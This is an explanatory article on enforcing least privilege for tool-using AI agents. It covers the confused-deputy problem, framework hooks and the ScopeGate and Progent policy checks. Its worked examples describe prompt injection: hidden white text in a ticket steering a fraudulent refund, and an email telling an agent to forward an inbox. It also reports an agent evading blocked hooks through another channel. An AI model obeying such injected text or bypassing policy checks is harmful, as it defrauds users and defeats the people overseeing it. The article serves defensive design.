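# Least privilege for AI agents: policy checks in shared frameworks and identities from central systems

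## AI agents, credentials and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by using a large language model (LLM), a system that predicts text, to choose actions that other software carries out. It acts through tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a payment. Most of these functions reach services that require a credential, such as a password or a key, so whoever deploys an agent must also give it credentials. Those credentials usually permit far more than the task requires. The long-standing remedy in computer security is least privilege, the principle that each program or user gets only the access its task needs, but it has proved awkward to apply to agents.

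Agents can already reach a large number of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of them built to act on the world. All of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and call tools on other servers.

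### How an agent acts

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle that nearly every agent runs:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with a list of tools, giving the name of each and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments.
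3. The application's code reads the arguments out of the request and runs the function.
4. The code adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

Many developers use an agent framework, a reusable software library that runs this loop for them. Anthropic writes, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the description of a tool and later the result, but not the code in between. The credential normally sits with that code, which attaches it to the outgoing request at step 3.

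A tool call is only text until step 3, so ordinary software can inspect it and refuse it. Exceptions include the tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, where the application usually can't inspect the call until after it has happened. The problem arises at step 4, because whatever the tool fetched, including text written by a stranger, becomes part of the input from which the model produces its next call.

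### Credentials, tokens and scopes

People often confuse authentication, authorization and entitlement. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization is the decision whether to allow it. An entitlement is a recorded right, used in making that decision, for a principal to perform a particular operation on a particular resource. A principal is a person, program or agent whose authority somebody can state, limit and record. A bank's website authenticates a customer at login, then authorizes or refuses each transfer. The customer's right to draw on their own account, but not a neighbour's, is an entitlement.

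The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a fixed string the program sends with each request to a service's programming interface (API). Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such a key does not prove identity. Anyone with a copy can use it, and it gives broad access to the service.

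Access tokens are an improvement. An access token is a short-lived credential that a program presents to a service to show what it may do, and OAuth is the usual standard for issuing one. Roughly, a user signs in at the identity provider, the central system that authenticates an organisation's users and programs and issues assertions about them. An authorization server, often part of the same product, then gives the application a token for one service, with an expiry time and a list of scopes. A scope is a label for a class of permitted operations, such as reading mail. The application presents the token with every request, and the service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for that service and broad enough in scope. MCP also relies on OAuth, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher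 and colleagues (2026).

OAuth scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of *email.send*, which specifies neither the recipient nor the task. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets an application ask for authority over one particular transaction, but somebody still has to translate a plain-English task into those details, and no standard covers that step. Other extensions tie a token to a cryptographic key so that a thief cannot use a stolen copy, but they don't stop an agent from making the wrong request with a token it legitimately holds.

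### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Least privilege and complete mediation are two of the eight principles that *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out for computers that many people share. Under least privilege, a program or user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. A token that a server issues in the morning and a service accepts all day is arguably such a shortcut.

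They also wanted systems to refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A check is now said to *fail closed* when it refuses an action because a rule is missing or the check itself has broken.

Organisations have mostly fallen well short of least privilege, even without agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis across several cloud providers, in which identities used 1% of the permissions they held. It also cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed.

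Even if organisations achieved least privilege, it would not solve every problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

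The operating system checked that the compiler had authority to write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds them inadequate. A ban on output to other directories would break useful requests, some users had legitimate access to SYSX, and the billing file was not the only sensitive file in it. Narrower permission for the compiler would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have named the statistics file and wiped it.

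Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not state which one it was using for a given write. Security engineers now use "confused deputy" for any program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for a party who lacks that authority. Tymshare first let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify an object and carry permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not provide a capability for that file.

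### Why agents strain these ideas

An ordinary program has a fixed job, so an administrator can in principle list the permissions it needs. An agent told to resolve a customer's complaint may need the order history, the shipping records or neither, depending on the complaint. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". A permission set large enough for every task exceeds what any single task needs. Asking a person to approve each addition slows the work and, according to the NIST post, conditions people to click "allow" by reflex. Models also do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need without being told to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a higher-privilege tool in over 30% of cases,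 although a lower-privilege one would have sufficed.

Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). An agent's task, by contrast, arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. That seems right when the wording of the task determines what the agent needs to access. It is less convincing for "triage these tickets", an example from Surapani and colleagues, where the wording states a goal and the operations depend on what the tickets contain.

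The tickets themselves can contain prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that steers it as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that always treat the typed text as data. An LLM has no such division between instructions and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from its whole input, including the CV. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

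Developers can make prompt injection succeed less often by training models to rank instructions by source, or by marking outside text as data. Surapani and colleagues argue that a success rate of a few percent is still too high for irreversible actions, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. David C advises designers to plan as though the attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, and to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that constrains what the system can do. If that advice is sound, the agent's permissions determine the most harm an attack can do, however good the model is at spotting tricks.

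Agents also involve more parties than Hardy's compiler did. The person who asked for the task, the model that selects the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be distinct, and the service often has only the credential to identify who is making the request. A common shortcut is to give the agent an employee's own login, but then nobody can tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, a seller of identity software, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on agents jointly with five other agencies and named accountability gaps and privilege escalation among the risks. TechInformed reports the agencies' warning that an over-privileged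 agent can make a single compromise more damaging.

### A refund of 900 dollars

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, in which a shop runs a support agent that reads customers' tickets, looks up orders and issues refunds. Its refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination account, and calls a payment service with an access token whose scope covers refunds. A customer sends a complaint about an order that cost 120 dollars. The ticket also contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to refund 900 dollars to a different account.

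The agent fetches the ticket, and the hidden text enters the conversation with the rest. Suppose the injection works, and the model returns a tool call for 900 dollars to the other account. The framework runs the call and attaches the token. The payment service then goes through its checks, with the same outcome as for an honest refund:

| Check at the payment service | 120 dollars to the customer | 900 dollars to another account |
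|---|---|---|
| Token genuine and in date | Yes | Yes |
| Token meant for this service | Yes | Yes |
| Scope covers refunds | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on amount or account in the token | None | None |
| Outcome | Paid | Paid |

The credential alone permits the call, although a payment service with its own rule against refunds above the purchase price would block it. Removing the refund tool would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing its job. The shop therefore needs per-call authorization, which determines whether the agent can make a particular call with particular values, in addition to capability gating, which determines which tools the agent can call.

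The rule is that a refund may not exceed what the customer paid and must go back to the account the payment came from. The check must get both the amount paid and the account from the order records. If it took the price from the model's arguments, the hidden text could set the price as well. Even a correct rule would allow a long run of small refunds, which only a limit on totals across calls would catch.

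A policy enforcement point is the place where software allows or blocks an action according to a rule. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between putting it close to the model, where a check has more of the task's context, and putting it close to the resource, where the check is harder to get around. The following sections describe cases with enforcement at three places.

One place for a policy check is the agent framework, between the model's tool call and its execution. Code there can read the call's arguments and the conversation, so it could compare a 900-dollar request to the payment service with the order. The check has no effect on calls that reach the payment service by another route.

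Another is a gateway, a server in front of the tools that receives calls from all the company's agents, whatever framework each one uses. A gateway can apply one set of company rules to the amount and the account, but it usually receives the call without the conversation that led to it, so it has no record that the figure of 900 came from a customer's ticket.

The remaining place to limit the agent's access is the identity system that issues its token. Before the agent opens the ticket, this system can refuse it a token, narrow the token's scopes, shorten the token's life, and record which agent is acting and for whom.

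## What LangChain, LlamaIndex and other frameworks check before an agent acts

An agent framework is the first software to handle a model's tool call, so it is the first place where code could stop the 900-dollar refund. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether three common frameworks do this on their own. Two of them, LangChain (with its companion library LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, are open-source libraries for building agents of any kind. The third, the Stripe Agent Toolkit, is the payments company Stripe's own framework for turning its payment operations into tools.

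The June 2026 audit examined whether each framework runs a deterministic, fail-closed authorization check on a tool call's actual argument values after the model emits the call and before it takes effect. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher in Chile, read the public source code at fixed commits, which are saved versions that anyone can look up, and did not attack any live service. All three frameworks provide capability gating, but none performs this per-call authorization by default.

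### A refund on its way through LangChain

In LangChain's classic design, the refund call goes through four steps:

1. A parser turns the model's output into an object with a tool name, here *issue_refund*, and the arguments, here an order number, 900 dollars and an account.
2. The dispatcher looks up the name in a table of the tools that the developer registered.
3. LangChain's shared tool code usually checks the shape of the arguments, for example that the amount is a number and the account is a string.
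4. The same code calls the developer's refund function, which sends the request to the payment service with the token attached.

The lookup at step 2 is capability gating, and the refund passes because the agent needs the tool for its job. Step 3 would reject the words "nine hundred" in a numeric field, but it accepts the attacker's account number because it is a valid string, like the customer's. No default code between steps 3 and 4 compares the amount or the account with a policy, which is where that check belongs. LangGraph also lacks this check. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions that LangChain runs when a tool starts or finishes, but these are for observation, and their return values do not block the call.

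LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and calls it with whatever arguments the model supplied. If the tool doesn't exist, the model gets a "not found" message and may try again, and nobody receives a security alert. The Stripe toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, and a developer can give it a restricted API key that covers only some of Stripe's operations. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for amount, currency and customer. Stripe's remote MCP server may add its own checks, but Mellafe Zuvic did not examine it.

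The finding is about the frameworks' default behavior. A developer can put the check inside the refund function itself, which protects the agent from this attack whatever the framework does. The audit therefore gives no estimate of how many working agents have the gap.

### What the frameworks promise

The frameworks do not claim to be authorization systems. OpenAI, which publishes its own agent framework, writes in *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026) that "Your code executes the actual logic." Mellafe Zuvic accepts this division of labour, describes the findings as candidates for hardening, and does not ask for an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The developers of a general-purpose library cannot know that one shop's order cost 120 dollars, so somebody at the shop has to supply the rule.

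That is a good reason to have no built-in rule, but a weaker reason to run a tool when no rule exists. A framework could refuse to run any tool that moves money or changes data until the developer attaches a policy. Every quick prototype would then fail at first, which is probably a large part of why the audited frameworks don't do this.

Developers often write the rule into the agent's instructions instead, where the model may not follow it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research on the instruction files that agents load from a project folder. In those files, 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding code.

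How much this matters depends on how often models attempt calls they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injected instructions. Twelve cheaper models, which a company might choose for high-volume traffic, attempted the unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 19%. Individual models ranged from 100% for gpt-4o-mini to 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview. In a separate comparison, glm-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials when the injected instruction was crude, and in all of them when it was worded as a necessary step in the user's task.

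Those rates measure attempts in a sandbox that blocked any real effect. The comparison of wordings used one author's collection of attacks and tested single exchanges rather than long conversations. Newer models may well do better, but a shop that picks a cheap model for its support tickets can probably still expect some bad calls to reach the framework.

### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, an open-source check that receives each proposed call after the model has produced it and before the tool runs. No language model takes part in the decision. It has five stages:

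1. **Scope.** The policy lists the tools it governs, and ScopeGate refuses any other, including a misspelt variant of a listed name.
2. **Allowed values.** For each argument that the operator has chosen to restrict, the policy holds a set of permitted values. ScopeGate refuses a call with a value outside the set.
3. **Money ceiling.** When a tool pays or refunds money, ScopeGate accepts only an ordinary finite number from zero up to a limit that the operator sets.
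4. **Protection against repeats.** A tool that changes something can require an idempotency key, an identifier by which the receiving service recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once. The key has to come from trusted code, and ScopeGate refuses the call if it is missing.
5. **Default denial.** Only a call that passes every stage runs. If the check itself hits an error, ScopeGate refuses the call.

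Everything in the policy must come from the operator and stay fixed for the whole conversation. Under Mellafe Zuvic's strict reading, even a list that a model drafted months earlier would break this condition, because whatever corrupts the call might also have corrupted the list. That rules out designs such as Progent, in which a language model drafts the rules.

The published algorithm denies unknown tools by default, but not unknown arguments. Stage 2 checks only the arguments that have a list, so an argument the operator forgot to restrict passes unchecked. Stage 4 checks only that a key is present, so the payment service still has to recognise the duplicate.

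Before ScopeGate can judge the 900-dollar refund, the shop has to write a policy. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests the set of allowed accounts had one member, a merchant's own account. The shop can't use a fixed set like that, because every customer pays from a different account. Ordinary code would have to load the right account from the order records when the ticket opens, going by the customer's login rather than by anything written in the ticket. Suppose the shop does this, and sets the refund ceiling at 1,000 dollars because that is the price of its most expensive product. The table adds a variant of the attack in which the customer simply asks for too much money back:

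| Stage | 120 dollars to the paying account | 900 dollars to another account | 900 dollars to the paying account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Allowed values | Pass | Refused | Pass |
| Money ceiling (1,000 dollars) | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| Idempotency key | Pass | Not reached | Pass |
| Outcome | Paid | Not paid | Paid |

ScopeGate stops the original attack at the account. But it lets a dishonest customer collect 900 dollars on a 120-dollar order, because its ceiling is a constant, while the shop's rule compares the refund with the price of the order. The shop could set the ceiling for each conversation, at 120 dollars here, and ScopeGate would then refuse the inflated refund. This seems to meet the requirement that the policy be fixed, provided that trusted code looks up the price before the model reads the ticket. But much of the protection then comes from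 the code that fills in the policy, which ScopeGate doesn't supply.

Surapani and colleagues count any request that retrieves information as a tool invocation that needs authorization, even when the risk is low. If the hidden text contained an instruction to look up another customer's order, ScopeGate would block the lookup only if the shop had also restricted the order number.

### How Mellafe Zuvic tested it

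Mellafe Zuvic wrote the control, its policy and the tests. The basic demonstration used real LangChain code with a simulated merchant. It simulated a compromised model's output with a fixed tool call to change the merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's default dispatch carried out the change. When the same call went through ScopeGate first, the allowed-values check blocked it and the tool never ran. A companion demonstration reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex's default behavior.

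The next test was a set of 48 fixed bypass attempts. They included account names with invisible characters or look-alike letters, arguments of the wrong type, altered tool names, odd amounts and missing idempotency keys. The final version blocked all of them.

An earlier prototype had let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), the special value computers use for the result of an undefined calculation. The prototype refused amounts greater than the ceiling, but any test of whether NaN is greater than something comes out false. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, so it refuses NaN. The bug is a small example of why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of permissions to lists of prohibitions.

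Mellafe Zuvic also had a model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told it after each refusal which stage had refused the call. The model made 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate refused all the unauthorized calls and allowed the harmless ones. In simulated payment conversations, three models each attempted an unauthorized payout in all 10 trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. In a separate test of whether ScopeGate was too strict, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

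These numbers are small. Even if the ten legitimate calls had been a random sample of a company's traffic, seeing no refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, and they fitted a policy written for the test. The bypass results are more convincing because short deterministic code has fewer ways to go wrong than a model, though Mellafe Zuvic does not claim that a bypass is impossible. None of the tests addresses the harder question of whether a real company could write a policy that is neither too loose nor too strict for its own customers.

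### Hooks that can veto a call

Developers don't have to modify a framework to add such a check. The main ones provide hooks, which are points in the agent loop where the framework runs code that the developer supplies. LangChain and Microsoft call such code middleware. LangChain's *Custom middleware*, OpenAI's *Guardrails* and Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* document the hooks of three frameworks, and only some of these hooks can reliably stop a tool call:

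| Framework | Hook | When it runs | Can it veto the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | *wrap_tool_call* | Around each tool call | Yes, by not calling the function that runs the tool |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrail | Before and after a tool that the developer defined | Yes, by rejecting the call or halting the run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrail | On the user's first message | Not reliably, because the tool may already have run |
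| Microsoft Agent Framework | Function middleware | Around each function call | Yes, by not calling the next step in the chain |

LangChain passes *wrap_tool_call* the request and a handler, a function that runs the tool. The middleware can call the handler once, several times or not at all. LangChain describes the purpose of *wrap_tool_call* as "retries, monitoring, or modification" and does not mention authorization. The hook can be used for an entitlement check, but LangChain did not design it around that use, and some of the general advice is poorly suited to such checks.

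LangChain advises developers not to let errors in middleware crash the agent. A developer could follow that advice by catching the error and running the tool anyway, but then a broken check would allow every call. Returning a refusal to the model would keep the agent running and still block the call.

The order of middleware also matters, because the first in the list wraps all the others. LangChain recommends putting critical middleware first. But if the shop puts its refund check there and a later middleware retries failed tools up to three times, the check approves the refund once while the tool may run more than once. A later middleware could also change the arguments after the approval. An entitlement check is therefore safer at the end of the list, next to the tool, where it receives the final arguments on every attempt.

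The main limitation of tool guardrails in the OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) is that they apply only to functions the developer defines. They do not cover tools hosted by OpenAI or the built-in tools for running shell commands, patching files and operating a computer, so they miss the tools with the broadest powers. A more recent version of OpenAI's documentation also lists handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, as an exception.

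Input guardrails are no substitute for checks at the tool, because they examine only what the user sent to the first agent and, by default, run in parallel with the model to save time. If a shop employee types "handle the next ticket", an input guardrail checks those words but not a hidden instruction that arrives later in a tool result. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore tells developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. The guide also describes approvals, in which the SDK pauses before running a marked tool until a person or policy decides whether to allow it. For agents that do security work, OpenAI recommends comparing the target, arguments and caller's identity with an approved scope, and refusing the action if the reviewer times out, but it leaves developers to build that enforcement.

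Microsoft's function middleware receives the arguments after the framework has validated their shape. The audit found no check at that point in LangChain's default path. In the Python version, a check can block the function by not continuing the chain or by raising a special exception. The .NET version also has a *Terminate* setting, which stops the loop from sending the function's result back to the model but does not by itself prevent the function from running.

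### One check that every team inherits

A hook helps only if someone writes the check it runs. In a large company, dozens of teams may build agents, and each would have to remember to write the refund rule. Many companies have a platform team that maintains shared tools, and that team can write the check once and distribute it as a package.

*Building Governed AI Agents* uses an invented private equity firm to show how a shared policy can be distributed. The platform team keeps the policy in its own repository and wraps it as a Python package. Other teams install the package with one command, import it, and upgrade it to get changes, which are recorded in the repository's history. The rules in OpenAI's example screen text for personal data, abusive content, attempts to talk the model out of its instructions, and off-topic questions. Every rule scored 100% on the firm's 21-item test set, but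 no item tests whether a particular employee may perform a particular action. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a similar ready-made package for LangChain, which runs safety checks before and after each model call.

The same package could carry an entitlement check, roughly as follows:

1. The platform team supplies a function that creates an agent with the check already installed, and teams use it in place of the framework's own.
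2. When a user logs in, the application stores the user's verified identity where the model cannot write.
3. On every tool call, the check sends that identity, the tool's name and the arguments to a policy engine, a program that compares requests with rules.
4. The tool runs only if the policy engine explicitly allows it. A refusal, a missing rule or a timeout all produce a refusal, which the check also logs.

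Hexgate sells a similar library. According to its product page, the library looks up the caller's role at each tool call and returns a decision to allow the call, deny it or require approval. It works with LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and several other frameworks.

An engineer's first-hand account, *AI Platform Policy in Practice* (2026), describes a platform that checks policy when a run is requested and again before each tool call. When a user starts a capability, meaning one of the jobs the platform offers, the policy engine receives details of the user, the capability, the project, the customer organisation and the channel through which the request came. If this first check fails, the run doesn't start. The engineer concedes that the later checks seem repetitive but argues that a platform should not trust a single check at the start. For the shop, the first check could establish that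 an employee may use the refund agent, but it couldn't cover the 900-dollar figure, which doesn't exist until the model has read the ticket.

Even with a shared package, teams can build an agent directly from the framework, stay on an old version, or install their own middleware in a way that interferes with the shared check. In the TanStack AI library, for example, the first middleware to return a decision about a tool call settles it, and TanStack skips the rest. A team that places its own hook ahead of the shared one could unintentionally bypass the company's check. Microsoft's framework lets developers attach middleware either to an agent, for all its runs, or to a single run, and a shared check belongs on the agent. A platform team could also refuse to deploy any agent that lacks the package, so that the check depends less on each team's care.

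### In the process, beside it or at a gateway

Mellafe Zuvic writes that ScopeGate's decision function can run in middleware in the agent's own process, in a sidecar, or in a central gateway. A sidecar is a separate program on the same machine through which the agent sends its requests. Security is supposed to be the same in all three if every call with side effects passes through the check and the model can't reach the policy. Those conditions are much easier to meet in some places than in others. The tests covered only the in-process version.

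*Secure Agents*, a personal post, argues that authorization belongs in framework hooks because the framework already runs the developer's code in the agent's process between the model's choice of a tool and the tool's execution. That code can have access to the conversation, the user's identity and the order record. Checks in the agent's process can also be fast. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, built Python wrappers that record and check what an agent does, and their wrapper for actions added a median of 22 microseconds over 2,500 calls. A check that has to query a policy engine over a network would take longer.

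A record of what an agent has already done may be as useful to a check as speed. Shah and Kathrotia simulated 120 runs with planted faults, such as an old approval that the agent reused after its software had rolled back to an earlier state. A log of tool calls alone revealed 17% of the faults, while records that also covered memory, approvals and rollbacks revealed 98%. They chose faults that span these different records, so the gap is larger than it would be in everyday use. But the shop's agent could easily reuse an approval. After issuing a refund that a manager approved, it could crash, resume and issue the refund again, and a check that examines each call separately would not catch the repeat.

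The argument against checking policy inside the agent's own process is strongest when the agent can run code. Microsoft describes its own experience with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs cloud services. In the first design, the policy code ran on the same machine as code written by the model. The engineers concluded that an agent in that position can read, modify, disable or bypass a policy hook, so they moved enforcement outside the agent's environment. Even then, they found that the agent could perform an action they had blocked in one tool by using another channel that bypassed the hooks. A support agent that has three fixed tools and can't run code can't tamper with its middleware like this, and for the shop, the more likely problem is that a developer forgets the hook.

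A sidecar separates the check from the agent's code and works with any programming language. It prevents the agent's code from bypassing the check only if it also holds the credential. If the agent's process keeps a copy of the refund token, code there can call the payment service directly. The sidecar also has no access to the conversation unless the application sends it.

A gateway moves the check off the machine. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* describes this approach in the products of Salesforce, which sells business software and agents. Salesforce's platform carries the user's identity through every step of an agent's work and routes all data access through one enforcement layer. That layer applies the same policies whether a request comes from a person, a program or an agent, so the limits don't depend on how the agent behaves. Krishnaprasad gives no test results.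 Centralising the check also makes the gateway a single point of failure, and with a fail-closed design, every agent that depends on it stops when it goes down.

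## Progent: rules written for each task and checked at each tool call

ScopeGate's protection depends on a policy that an operator writes before the conversation starts. That suits an agent with one job, but an assistant that sorts email in the morning and books travel in the afternoon would need a policy loose enough for both. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model write a new policy for each task. The researchers, from UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and the National University of Singapore, first posted the design in April 2025 and have revised it since.

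The model drafts the rules and suggests changes to them as tool results come in, but ordinary code applies the rules to decide whether each tool call goes ahead. A separate program checks whether each suggested change would let the agent do anything new. If it would, the change needs approval.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

A Progent policy is a list of rules, and each rule has four parts:

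- **Effect.** The rule either allows or forbids a call.
- **Tool.** It applies to one named tool.
- **Conditions.** These restrict the call's arguments. They can compare numbers, look a value up in a list, or test text against a pattern, and the author of a rule can join them with "and", "or" and "not".
- **Fallback.** This is what happens in place of a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message to the model.

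For the shop, a Progent rule might allow *issue_refund* when the order number is 4417, the amount is at most 120 dollars and the account is the one that paid. This rule ties the ceiling to a particular order, which ScopeGate can't do within a single policy because it has a set of permitted values for each argument and one ceiling per tool.

Progent checks a call in a fixed order:

1. It selects the rules for the tool that the agent called.
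2. It tests the "forbid" rules, and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules, and lets the call through if one matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

By default, a blocked call produces an error message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so the agent can try another route.

An organisation can also write generic policies by hand, which stay fixed throughout the task. Progent applies these first and uses the model's rules only when the generic ones neither allow nor forbid the call. The model therefore can't lift a generic ban or tighten a generic permission for a particular task.

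### Narrowing, expansion and monotonic confinement

The model drafts the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has fetched anything. Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, so an attacker cannot influence this draft.

Later changes are riskier because they depend on what the tools return. After each call, a model decides whether the result could require a policy change. It receives the call but not the result, which keeps an attacker's text out of this decision. If a change might be necessary, a model reads the result and writes a new version of the policy. An injection can influence this version, so Progent compares it with the old one before using it.

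The comparison uses an SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. Given an old policy P and a proposed policy P′, the solver looks for a call that is in A(P′) but not in A(P):

- If there is no such call, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P). The change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once.
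- If there is one, the change is an expansion, and Progent waits for approval.

Suppose the old rule allows refunds up to $120 and the proposed rule allows them up to $900. A refund of $121 satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so the change is an expansion. A change that removed five permissions and added one would also be an expansion.

It follows that between one approval and the next, the set of allowed calls can shrink or stay the same but never grow:

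A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property *monotonic confinement*. It holds no matter how badly an injection has misled the model, because the solver's comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Monotonic confinement guarantees only that the policy gets no broader than its initial draft, which may already be too broad. Users can also approve an expansion they should have refused. Some attacks need no forbidden call. For example, an attacker might persuade a travel agent to prefer one legitimate hotel over another, or make the agent write something misleading in its final answer.

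A less obvious problem is that narrowing the policy can help the attacker. Suppose an employee types "refund the customer in the next ticket". The request contains no price or account, so the initial policy might allow *issue_refund* with any values. The agent then reads the ticket, and the hidden text steers the model towards a rule that allows only a refund of 900 dollars to the attacker's account. Because this rule allows fewer calls than the old one, Progent would apply it without asking anyone, and the payment would go through. Monotonic confinement would still hold, since the initial policy already allowed that payment.

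### A to-do list and a request to forward the inbox

Shi and colleagues illustrate the design with a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from alice@gmail.com with the subject "TODOs for the week". At the start, nobody can tell from this request which tools the agent will need. The policy goes through five versions, one for each step:

| Step | Tool call | Policy in force | Result and next policy |
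|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the email | P1 allows only a search for this sender and subject | The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. P2 adds tools to read email, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. This is an expansion and needs approval. |
| 2 | Look up Slack details | P2 | The user's Slack name is "alice". P3 allows Slack messages only to that name. This is a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once. |
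| 3 | Read the 20 latest emails | P3 | One email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. P4 is the same as P3. |
| 4 | Email the inbox to eve@evil.com | P4 | No rule allows the email tool, so Progent blocks the call. |
| 5 | Post the summary to "alice" on Slack | P5, the same as P4 | The call matches a rule, and the user gets the summary. |

P4 is the same as P3 if the model ignores the injected instruction and proposes nothing new. If the model instead follows the instruction and proposes a rule that allows the email tool, the solver flags an expansion. The approver can then refuse the rule, which also leaves P4 the same as P3.

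The approval after step 1 seems to me the more revealing one.

The to-do list and the injected instruction both arrive in emails and lead to requests for more tools. The solver can't distinguish them, because each adds calls that the old policy did not allow. The approver has to recognise that the user asked for the items on the list and did not ask for the inbox to go to Eve. An address at evil.com makes that easy, but one that resembled a colleague's would be harder to spot. P3 also doesn't restrict the text of the Slack message, so injected text could still affect the summary.

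### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

The Progent team tested its own system on two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates assistants for banking, Slack, travel and office work, with working tools and invented data. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 variants in which a tool result contains an injected instruction, according to *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026). ASB covers ten agent scenarios and five templates for the attacker's text. Both benchmarks measure utility (the share of users' tasks the agent completes) and attack success (the share of cases in which it does what the attacker wanted).

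In the main tests, gpt-4o served as the agent and also wrote the policies. Without a defence, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and Progent cut that to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that promote one legitimate hotel over another, since Progent does not try to stop those. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools for the task. Rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

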